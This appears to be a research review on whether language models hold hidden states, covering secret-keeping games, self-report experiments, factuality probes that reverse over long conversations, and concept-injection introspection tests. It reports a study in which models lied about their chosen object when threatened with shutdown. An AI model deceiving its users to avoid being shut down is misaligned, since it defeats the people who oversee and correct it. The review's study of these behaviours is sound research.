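Shkolnikov's models used a secret reliably when it was in their context. When the text included "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they assigned about 99.9% of the answer probability to that option. Both models also correctly gave the value the index referred to in all 160 cases. When Shkolnikov had the models pick an option and then added it to the conversation, their later answers matched it in about 99% of forks.

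The same control changes how to interpret an apparent change in a model's belief. Luo and colleagues asked a model for its secret at different turns, using a separate fork of the conversation each time. The answers drifted, which they interpreted as a change in the model's belief about the secret. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the context contained no secret and almost none when it did.

Shanahan and colleagues had already noted that a model could keep a real secret by recording it in a hidden monologue or in code. Hidden reasoning can do this if the software keeps it between turns, as it does by default for many current models. Random sampling then produces an actual word, which can differ between games. Baldelli and colleagues' proof no longer applies, because the replies depend on more than the visible conversation.

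Hidden reasoning helps only while it is in the context. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its reasoning. The summary of the first turn gave the secret word as GALAXY. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the model answered that it did not, and the summary of that turn referred to JUNGLE.

For a model with hidden reasoning, a researcher can run the fork test with the earlier reasoning in the context and then without it. If the model passes only with the reasoning, the secret was in that text. If it passes either way, the visible conversation or the weights must favour one answer. The reasoning also has to include the secret itself, since a model that writes only "I'll pick a word" hasn't recorded which word.

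A written record also makes it possible to test for lying. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, had three models play Twenty Questions and write their chosen object in a separate field on every turn. They then copied the conversation and asked about a different remaining object in each copy. They counted a game as deceptive if the model denied that any of these objects was its choice. No model did this under the ordinary rules. When the researchers threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B did so in 42% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27% and GPT-4o in none.

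Without the record, denying every object would be the same error that GPT-OSS 20B made in Hangman, but the record shows that the model has made a choice, which the denials contradict. However, the model fills in the field again on every fork, so it might change its object, writing "banana" when asked about an apple and "apple" when asked about a banana. Comparing the field before and after the fork would distinguish a false denial from a change of object.

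Kocakir and Ugurdag propose keeping the secret outside the model. A server draws the number and stores it where the model can't read it, and ordinary code scores the guesses. Before the first guess, the server also publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the number and a long random string. At the end it reveals the number and the string, and the player's app checks that they produce the published hash. This makes it practically impossible for the host to switch numbers during the game. The player can be confident that there was a secret number, but it was held by the system around the model.

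### States that these games do not test

A model that fails at Hangman could still have other states that interest researchers, because many of them don't depend on an arbitrary choice. Nothing in a request for a secret number favours 48213 over 90175, so we expect the choice to vary from game to game, and a model can't produce that variation without writing something down. By contrast, a story about an ambush could produce the same pattern of values inside a model every time the model reads it, and that pattern could affect its answers to an anxiety questionnaire.

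Training can also give a model a secret that never appears in the conversation. The secret is stored in the weights, so it is the same in every conversation. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 copies of a small Google model, each trained to give clues about one word without using it. The researchers looked for patterns of activations, the values computed inside the model, that appeared in a trained copy but not in the original model reading the same transcripts. For 17 of the 21 copies, at least one of these patterns had the secret word among its four closest matches.

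Other states depend on the text and last only a short time. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that a model's activations can show its answer before the model states it. This also happened with wrong answers, including eight cases where the activations showed the answer an average of about nineteen tokens early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites evidence that Claude plans a rhyme before it finishes the line of a poem. The preceding text can determine a rhyme or an answer, whereas a request to think of any number leaves the choice open.

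## What a model's reports about itself can show

The simplest way to look for a hidden state is to ask the model about it. Suppose an assistant has failed at the same task ten times and, when the user asks how things are going, answers "I feel strained". This self-report has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Why the model gives this answer | What we would expect |
|---|---|---|
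| It tracks an internal state | Something inside the model changed during the failures and affects the answer | Changing that state directly changes the answer, even if the text stays the same |
| It continues the text plausibly | In human writing, people complain after ten failures | Another model that reads the transcript predicts the same answer |
| It belongs to a role | The model is playing a character, such as a tired colleague | With a cheerful character, the complaint disappears |
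| Training taught the phrase | The developer rewarded answers like this one | A version without that training answers differently |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A model might represent the situation as frustrating and use that representation to write what a tired colleague would write. A denial of frustration is no easier to interpret, because a developer can also train a model to answer "I'm fine" whatever is happening inside it.

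Lin counts a model's answer about itself as a measurement only if the property being measured exists in the model and changes in that property cause changes in the answer. Lin uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases where predicting likely text produces the expected answer without the psychological process the test is meant to measure.

### A reset tool that resets nothing

If a model's report that it feels strained describes how a task is going, the report shouldn't become more positive while the task stays hopeless. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tests whether self-reports are semantically invariant, meaning that they stay the same when the wording of the context changes but the model's practical situation does not.

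GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data that would pass a validation check. The software rejected every submission, giving a new reason each time, and the models were not told that success was impossible. With every tool call, they had to describe their state in words and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

In one condition, the models also had a reset tool, described as a way to return to a neutral state and recommended for "elevated processing strain or resistance". Calling it only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, the models had a neutral tool that returned a message that the system was working normally. Szeider ran each model ten times per condition and compared its rating when it called the tool with its rating on the next call.

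| Change in rating | Reset tool | Neutral tool | Relief wording in description only | Relief wording in message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the reset tool was used (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39). None of the study's 200 runs succeeded, so progress on the task can't explain the fall. In one example, Opus 4.5's report changed from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. GPT-5.1's ratings averaged only 2.1 when it called the tool, so they had little room to fall, and the difference between its results with the reset tool and the neutral tool could be due to chance.

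The last two columns show what happened when Szeider replaced either the tool's message or its description with plainer text. Szeider concludes that the description was the main cause, but this is clearer for Grok 4 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where either the original message or the original description alone had the full effect. The plainer versions were still suggestive, since the message said that the processing state had been reset and the description mentioned "a fresh start".

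The models chose when to use the tools, and only the reset tool came with advice to use it under strain. This complicates the comparison, because an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one whatever happens in between. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem, because Szeider decided which tool each run had. Between the first ten calls and the calls after the fortieth, Grok 4's average rating rose by 2.78 points with the neutral tool and by 1.26 with the reset tool. The rise was also smaller with the reset tool in the other three models, though only slightly in Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.62 against 0.75). Triggering the reset at random moments would give a cleaner estimate of its immediate effect.

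Szeider also tested whether the models were simply following the tool's suggestion. New instructions told them that words such as "strain" and "baseline" were cosmetic and that their ratings should depend only on whether submissions succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still gave lower ratings after the reset. Opus 4.5 never used the tool under these instructions, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a clear result.

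The lower ratings lasted for several calls:

| Mean rating | When calling the reset tool | Next call | Five calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 1.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.00 | 2.55 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.66 | 3.14 | 3.21 |
| Grok 4 | 4.52 | 3.14 | 3.84 |

The effect persisted within one conversation, where the tool's description and message were still in the context, along with the model's own lower ratings, which it could copy. Almost a third of Grok 4's calls were to the reset tool, so it had probably used the tool again within five calls. Szeider did not test whether any of the effect lasted into a new conversation.

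### Inaccurate reports or a changed state

All four models failed the invariance test, but their reports could still have been accurate. Let c be the context, z an internal state that the model computes from it, and r the report. If the report tracks the state, then

$$c \rightarrow z \rightarrow r$$

Szeider changed the wording and observed the models' reports. The reports would change if they followed the wording and had nothing to do with the models' internal states, but they would also change if they described those states perfectly and the wording changed the states. The experiment kept the models' progress on the task fixed, but that does not guarantee that their internal states stayed fixed.

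Szeider compares this to the placebo effect. A patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill may be reporting the pain accurately, because expecting relief can reduce it. Similarly, reading about a reset might change how the model processes the rest of the conversation. Finding that the tool's description causes the effect doesn't settle whether the model's report is accurate, since placebos also work through what people believe about them.

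On either interpretation, the rating is a bad guide to how the task is going. A developer who stops a failing agent when its reported strain gets too high would let it keep running after a reset that lowered the rating but didn't help with the task. To find out whether the report was accurate, a researcher would need a measure of z that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

### Predicting the answer from the text

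A result is also hard to interpret if anyone who had read the same text could have predicted it. This is the main concern behind Schulz and Scheuber's alternatives criterion, under which researchers check whether anything other than a process shared with people explains a change in a machine.

The criterion comes from how neuropsychologists check test scores. A low score on a memory test could mean the patient has a poor memory, was distracted or failed on purpose. To detect deliberate failure, the psychologist can give a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or less out of 50 only about 0.3% of the time, so a patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

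Other explanations for a language model's reports about itself include playing a character, reacting to the format of the answer options, and reproducing questionnaire answers from the training text. Schulz and Scheuber consider extrapolation from training text the most important, since published writing describes both how people react to trauma and how they answer anxiety questionnaires.

The researchers test this by asking models that took no part in the experiment to forecast its results. They give each model the text meant to induce the state and tell it what they will measure. The model predicts the score of a person who has read the text and, separately, the score of a model that has read it. The researchers repeat this with several wordings and decide in advance how close a forecast must be to count as correct.

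At least two forecasting models should come from developers that did not make the model under study. If a copy of the studied model predicted the result correctly, it might only be giving the same answer to a differently worded question.

Schulz and Scheuber ran the test on the anxiety experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise after the trauma stories and the fall after the relaxation texts, but not the score for each combination of texts. All three denied knowing the study, but it may still have been in their training data.

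The correct forecasts mean that the experiment can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. They are not evidence that the state is absent, because people's scores after a frightening story are also predictable, and people do become anxious.

After the relaxation texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own scores fell further than any of the forecasts, and the difference remained in repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to study what happens inside the model, but not as evidence of an internal state, because forecasting models can be wrong for unrelated reasons.

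If the state comes from training, the context contains no text for a forecasting model to read. Researchers can instead take a copy of the model from before training and put the training examples, or a description of the training, in its context. If this "told copy" changes in the same way, reading the material was enough to produce the effect. None of the audited studies of models trained on text used either test.

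### Induced states as models of human disorders

Wekenborg and colleagues propose using language models as experimental systems for studying mental disorders. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they used standard texts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models. In Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg says the effects were specific to the emotion induced. For example, the sadness text raised ratings of sadness but not of anger or disgust. After reading it, a model also completed sentences more negatively, as sad people tend to do. A mindfulness exercise lowered the sadness ratings and removed this bias, but the mindfulness text also lowered ratings when the researchers had induced no emotion.

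Wekenborg bases the case on a comparison with animal research. Disabling a gene in a mouse can produce behaviour that resembles part of a personality disorder. Researchers can study this behaviour and test treatments on it without believing that the mouse has the disorder. Language models are more practical than mice because they can answer questions in words and researchers can repeat an experiment as often as they like. Researchers could also test a therapy's risks on models before exposing patients to it. Wekenborg suggests that new therapies might one day have to work on language models before going to human trials.

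Wekenborg accepts that a model may recognise the experiment and give the expected responses, but thinks the change in its output matters anyway. This is clearly right for some purposes. If messages from a stressed doctor make a clinical assistant's advice worse, the hospital needs to know, whatever the explanation. But a researcher who wants to use a model to learn how a therapy works in patients needs the relevant process to be the same in both.

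Schulz and Scheuber argue in their reply that a rat that stops trying to escape shocks is a useful model of depression only if some process in the rat also operates in depressed people. Unlike the rat, a language model has been trained on text about how sad people complete sentences and how they feel after a breathing exercise. They therefore recommend treating a therapy test on a language model as a forecast of how patients will respond, and checking it against human trials. The forecast can be useful even if nothing inside the model resembles sadness.

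In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea notes that the researchers measured the negative sentence completions in only one model. Sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the exercise. But the exercise lowered the ratings much more than a neutral condition did, so the fall wasn't just an effect of continuing the conversation.

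A better experimental model might need a different way of inducing the state. Schulz and Scheuber describe a study by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received shocks after seeing a face, others watched someone else receive them, and a third group was only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it, but the group that had only been told about the shock did not react when the face appeared too briefly for conscious recognition. For a language model, the equivalent of receiving shocks would be training in which rewards depend on its own actions and no text describes the state.

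It is also not yet known how long an in-context state lasts in a growing conversation. Wekenborg wants to build a platform with a "sad LLM" and an "angry LLM" that researchers could use for any test they like. The team is studying how many tasks a model can do in a chat before they have to induce the mood again, but has no results yet.

### When a report counts as introspection

Predictable answers can still be accurate, so researchers also need to decide what would make a report introspective. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a report is introspective if it accurately describes something inside the model and a causal process leads from that thing to the report. This definition doesn't require consciousness.

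Comșa and Shanahan's first example fails the test. Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. It said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They think it was imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

In Comșa and Shanahan's second example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from that style. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection.

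Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone can make this inference. If a man wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on him and concludes he has a fever, he hasn't introspected. They require privileged access, meaning the model must learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example of something people know about themselves through such access.

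Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four newer models, asking for factual, ordinary or crazy sentences. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and their accuracy was no better than chance. This is partly due to the design: crazy and factual sentences were equally common at every temperature, so a model that judged only by style would be right half the time. Still, the result shows that the wording of a request can easily break the link between the setting and the report. A report that is right only by luck also fails to meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition.

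Comșa and Shanahan prefer to have the model produce the sentence and the report in a single response. Any model can continue a transcript that another model wrote, so a report about an earlier turn may describe something that happened in a different model. If Ding and colleagues had asked GPT-5 how it felt during the programming sessions recorded with Claude, GPT-5 would have had no earlier state to report.

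If the event and the report are in a single response, the software also cannot discard reasoning or summarise the history between them. But the division between turns is partly a convention, because the model produces text one token at a time even within a single response. If the weights are unchanged and the full context is kept, the model has the same kind of access to a reply from turn 2 as to the sentence it has just written.

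### Asking can change the state

A report may track an internal state that the question has altered. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask*, using eight open models with 1 to 27 billion weights and a hundred ten-turn conversations for each. At every turn, they asked the model, in a branched copy of the conversation, to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9, and asked similar questions about its interest, focus and impulsiveness. They compared the ratings with the outputs of probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal values.

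Over the ten turns, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell. Where a rating and its probe were clearly related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings if the researchers read it before asking for the rating, and 13.6% if they read it after. Asking for the rating moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply moved it just as far.

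Changing the values inside the model along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But each rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases, when choosing among the four probes at random would give 8. A more sensitive comparison did find that ratings were somewhat more closely related to their own probes than to the others. The models also gave similar ratings when asked about the user's feelings instead of their own. Larger models may do better, although the results did not improve with size in the range tested.

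Even on a fork, then, a researcher who wants to know what the state was before the question has to measure it before asking.

### Claims and tests that self-reports support

Training can make some reports more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models on examples of accurate reports about how strongly different considerations influenced their choices. The models also became better at describing existing preferences that the training had not covered. In the two models tested, the correlation between reported and actual influence rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Because the researchers could check the reports against the models' choices, this is good evidence about reports of stable tendencies, though not about reports of passing moods.

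Without such a check, a self-report supports only a claim about what the model outputs under the stated conditions. A researcher can conclude from Szeider's data that Grok 4, when required to rate its state with every tool call, gave lower ratings after using a tool that promised relief. A developer may need to know this even if the ratings describe nothing inside the model. The conclusion does not extend to unprompted remarks about strain, which Szeider did not study, or to how the model behaves. In the persona experiments by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, for example, self-reports stayed steady while observers' ratings fell.

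Self-reports can also suggest what to test next. If a model reports strain after repeated failures, a researcher can check whether it also submits less careful work or gives up sooner, and whether the reset tool reverses these changes. The text could influence this behaviour too, so a forecast is again useful. The researcher can also look for a pattern of activations that appears before any question about strain, then change that pattern while keeping the text the same. If the report changes as predicted, the wording of the context can't explain the change.

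## What measurements inside the model add

Researchers can test a model's self-reports by altering its activations while the text stays the same. They can also read a state from the activations without asking the model about it.

### Reading a state and changing it

For every token, each layer passes a list of several thousand numbers to the next layer. A probe turns one of these lists into a single score. To build a probe for factuality, a researcher takes four steps:

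1. Collect true and false statements.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the list of numbers, h, at a chosen layer and token.
3. Fit a list of multipliers u and a constant b so that true statements get positive scores and false ones get negative scores.
4. Test the probe on new statements.

The score, and the probability it implies, are

$$\varphi(h) = u \cdot h + b, \qquad P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varphi(h)}}$$

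If each list had only two numbers, with h = (2, −1), u = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability would be 82%.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds a pattern v with strength α while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

To find a pattern for bread, a researcher can record the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". Adding this pattern to the activations while the model writes about something else tends to make the model mention bread. In concept injection, the researcher adds such a pattern and asks the model whether it notices anything.

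A probe can read a property accurately from a model's activations even if the model makes no use of that property. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a pattern to its activations on one of them. The model had to say which sentence it was. A probe had to identify the same sentence from the activations at the point where the model answers. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

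| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a probe could read the right answer from the activations, but the model did no better than guessing. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled examples while the model had none. A probe also got 37.2% right in a network with random weights, which can't have learned to inspect itself. The probe can succeed there because the alteration spreads to later tokens as the network computes.

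To show that a state affects behaviour, researchers have to change the state. They can do this by steering the model or by copying activations from one run into another (activation patching).

### A factuality probe that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a probe keeps measuring the same thing as a conversation goes on. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They added "Yes" and "No" separately to each question and recorded the activations while the model processed the answer. This let them compare how the model represented the true and the false answer, regardless of which one it would have given.

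They first trained a probe on general questions with nothing else in the context. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe had perhaps learned to recognise the answer expected of the model, which is usually the true one. For the main experiments, they therefore also trained the probe on opposite-day versions of the general questions, with each answer still labelled by whether it is true.

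To summarise the results, they added up the differences between the scores of the true answers a⁺ and the false answers a⁻:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\varphi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \varphi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

If the probe scores the true answer to a question 3 and the false one −2, the question contributes 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, because the probe now scores the false answer higher than the true one. A conversation that lowers every score equally leaves the margin unchanged.

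Lampinen and colleagues then put two conversations into the context. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

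| Correct answers | Empty context | After consciousness talk | After chakra talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

People disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness, so the chakra result is the clearer one.

Gemma had not written its side of either conversation. The researchers took one conversation from earlier research, had a different model write the other, and replayed both as if Gemma had taken part. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin reversed in much the same way. The reversal therefore doesn't require the model to have written the earlier replies, which is what we would expect of an in-context state.

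The representations changed much less when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. One about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a somewhat larger effect, but still far smaller than that of the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model adapts more when the transcript gives it a role to play than when the text is plainly fiction. This is plausible, but the stories and conversations also differed in content. Presenting the same claims once as a story and once as dialogue would isolate the effect of the framing.

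Two other results fit the role-playing account. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin switched back and forth as each side spoke. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers brought the margin much of the way back. If the conversation had erased what the model had learned about chakras, an exchange that taught it nothing new should not have helped so much.

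### What the probe means at turn 20

A probe that works in an empty context may measure something else 20 turns into a conversation. Suppose a company uses a factuality probe to stop its chatbot from saying false things. After a long conversation about chakras, the probe could score false statements about chakras as true and true ones as false. Testing it on general facts at the same turn would not reveal the problem, because it still scores those correctly. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer for their probe partly by how well the probe classified general questions after these conversations. The test also needs questions on the topic of the conversation.

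The same caution applies to probes for moods. When happiness ratings and probe scores moved in opposite directions in Martorell and Bianchi's study, either could have stopped measuring what it measured at the start.

The effect of steering can also change with the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras in an empty context. After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction made "yes" less likely. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar in both contexts, so researchers can't assume that an intervention's effect will either persist or reverse.

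These steering tests don't show that the factuality representations caused the model's answers. The main probe read activations after the answer was in the text, while the steering used a different direction, computed from activations just before the answer. Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

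### Lindsey's criteria for introspection

Probes bypass the model's own account of its state. To test that account, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them what they noticed. Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet four criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
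| Accuracy | The report is true | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different report | A model calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to |
| Internality | The model doesn't work out the state by reading its own output | A model infers from its odd earlier replies that someone has manipulated it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and the report comes from this | Steering towards "love" makes a model finish "I am thinking about" with that word |

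A model that guesses its temperature setting from the style of its own sentence, as in Comșa and Shanahan's example, fails the third criterion for introspection. The fourth is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. If asked "What are you thinking about?", a steered model could name the concept without recognising anything. To say whether it detects an injected thought, the model needs another step, because an injected pattern for bread, for example, doesn't itself contain the answer "yes".

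### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey told the models that a researcher could inject thoughts into them, then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" On injection trials, the software added the pattern for one of fifty words, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, since it could otherwise have noticed the word in its own output.

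Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. By the method used earlier for small counts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%, which is still well below 20%. The 20% figure is probably slightly too high, because Lindsey chose the best setting after trying many.

The model failed on most trials. In one, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The concept affected the reply even though the model did not report detecting it. Stronger injections often made the replies incoherent.

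Detection also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only two of the fifty replies from trials with an injection seemed to reflect the injected concept. An unprompted remark that something feels strange is therefore much weaker evidence than a "yes" in the main experiment.

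### Making a model accept a word as its own

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model's answer can depend on activations from an earlier turn. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply (a technique called prefilling). The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

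Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. The visible text was the same, but the model now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different word had much less effect. Injecting "bread" only after the prefilled reply did not work, so the timing mattered as well as the concept.

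The new answer was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word. But it shows that the model's judgment of its earlier reply depended on both the text and values it had computed before that reply, which the software keeps in the key-value cache.

This is strong evidence for an internal state within a session. The weights and the text were the same with and without the injection, so any reliable difference between the replies must come from the altered activations. A second model forecasting the replies from the transcript could not predict this difference. Szeider's reset-tool experiment could not provide such evidence because the text changed in that experiment.

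The experiments don't establish that models accurately report states that arise on their own. A model might detect a large artificial disturbance and still misreport whether ten failed tasks have changed its internal state.

### Ways to say yes without introspecting

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a general problem with experiments of this kind. The researcher wants to show the first of these two paths, but the second could produce the same accurate report:

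$$\text{intervention} \rightarrow \text{state} \rightarrow \text{report} \qquad\qquad \text{intervention} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

Morris and Plunkett call the second path causal bypassing. A model can easily name an injected concept this way, because a pattern that makes it talk about bread will also make it say "bread" when asked what it detects. They first thought that asking the model whether a concept had been injected avoided the problem, because the pattern for a concept has nothing to do with being injected.

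A reader replied with an analogy. A playwright who will win a bet by getting the word "aardvark" into a play might write a brain-stimulation scene in which a character reports seeing one. The character has to say "yes" before mentioning the aardvark, but nobody has observed anything. Similarly, an injected concept might make a model plan to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would let it do so. Morris and Plunkett added a note accepting that the detection result might not avoid bypassing.

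Lindsey tested this idea by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could now mention bread either way, but it still detected the injection in 18% of fifty trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two open models a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. Both models still detected some injections and gave no false positives. A plan to mention the concept is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though other forms of bypassing remain possible.

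Injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection or entropy* proposes measuring this by subtracting the effect of injection on a factual question from its effect on the detection question:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{detection}} - \Delta_{\text{factual}}$$

For example, if an injection raised the preference for "yes" by 3 units on the detection question and 2 units on whether the Earth is flat, only 1 unit would be specific to detection.

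Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the same for most plain factual questions in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They then asked Qwen3 about other strange possibilities, using the same kind of introduction as in the detection test. At one of the settings where detection worked well, the injected model said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the detection rates at the same layers, so a willingness to accept odd claims explains part of the effect but probably not all.

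### Probability matching

A model could also detect an injection indirectly. If the injected pattern makes the model expect words about bread, an ordinary sentence about an experiment becomes surprising, and the model might infer that something has happened to it. This is called probability matching. The model's report would still depend on the altered activations, but the model would be inferring the change from the text rather than examining its own state.

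In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that reacting to surprising text could not be the whole explanation. They showed injected models a transcript and asked whether another model had received an injection. A model that was only reacting to surprising text should say yes about the other model too. At some layers, models said yes far more often about themselves, and the researchers took this as evidence of direct access.

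They later lost confidence in this argument. The questions about another model had come in a much longer prompt. When they put the questions about the model itself in an equally long prompt, detection at those layers fell to a similar level. With a short prompt for both, the models still often said yes more to the questions about themselves, but the gap was smaller and depended on an unfamiliar chat format. The experiment therefore leaves open how much of the detection is direct.

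Their other results show more clearly what the models detect. At the best layer, Qwen3 detected an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, and Llama did so in 31.7%. Qwen3 gave no false positives in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of replies at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen3's wrong guesses, whatever concept the researchers had injected, and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

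When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen3 detected it about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that detection is largely "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects that something is unusual, and that continued steering helps it produce the right word. Similarly, if a model outputs "I feel strained", we could accept that something unusual is happening inside it without accepting that it is strain.

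In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that models retain the content. They injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed the first exchange, and removed it before asking about it. The probability of a "yes" answer was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. After they added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. Given a list of nine concepts, the model also identified several well above chance, but never cats or bread.

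This design rules out a continuing push on the answer. It doesn't fully rule out probability matching, because the altered activations from the first exchange could carry a trace of surprise at its text. Lederman and Mahowald also object that information about a concept can persist and affect an answer without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Wording mattered here too. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

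### Tracing the path to the report

Researchers can test these explanations by changing the steps between the injection and the answer. Macar and colleagues, a group that includes Lindsey, did this in Gemma 3 27B. They found features, or patterns of activity, in the later layers that normally promote the answer "no", and called them gates. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes".

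When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The features that most directly promoted "yes" had no comparable effect. These results are good evidence that the gates help cause the report, and they are hard to explain as a simple push towards "yes".

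The gates also show how training affects what a model reports. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The finished model detected injected thoughts in only 10.8% of trials, though the injection was weaker than in the gate experiments. Removing the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A model that reports nothing may therefore have registered the change but learned to deny noticing such changes.

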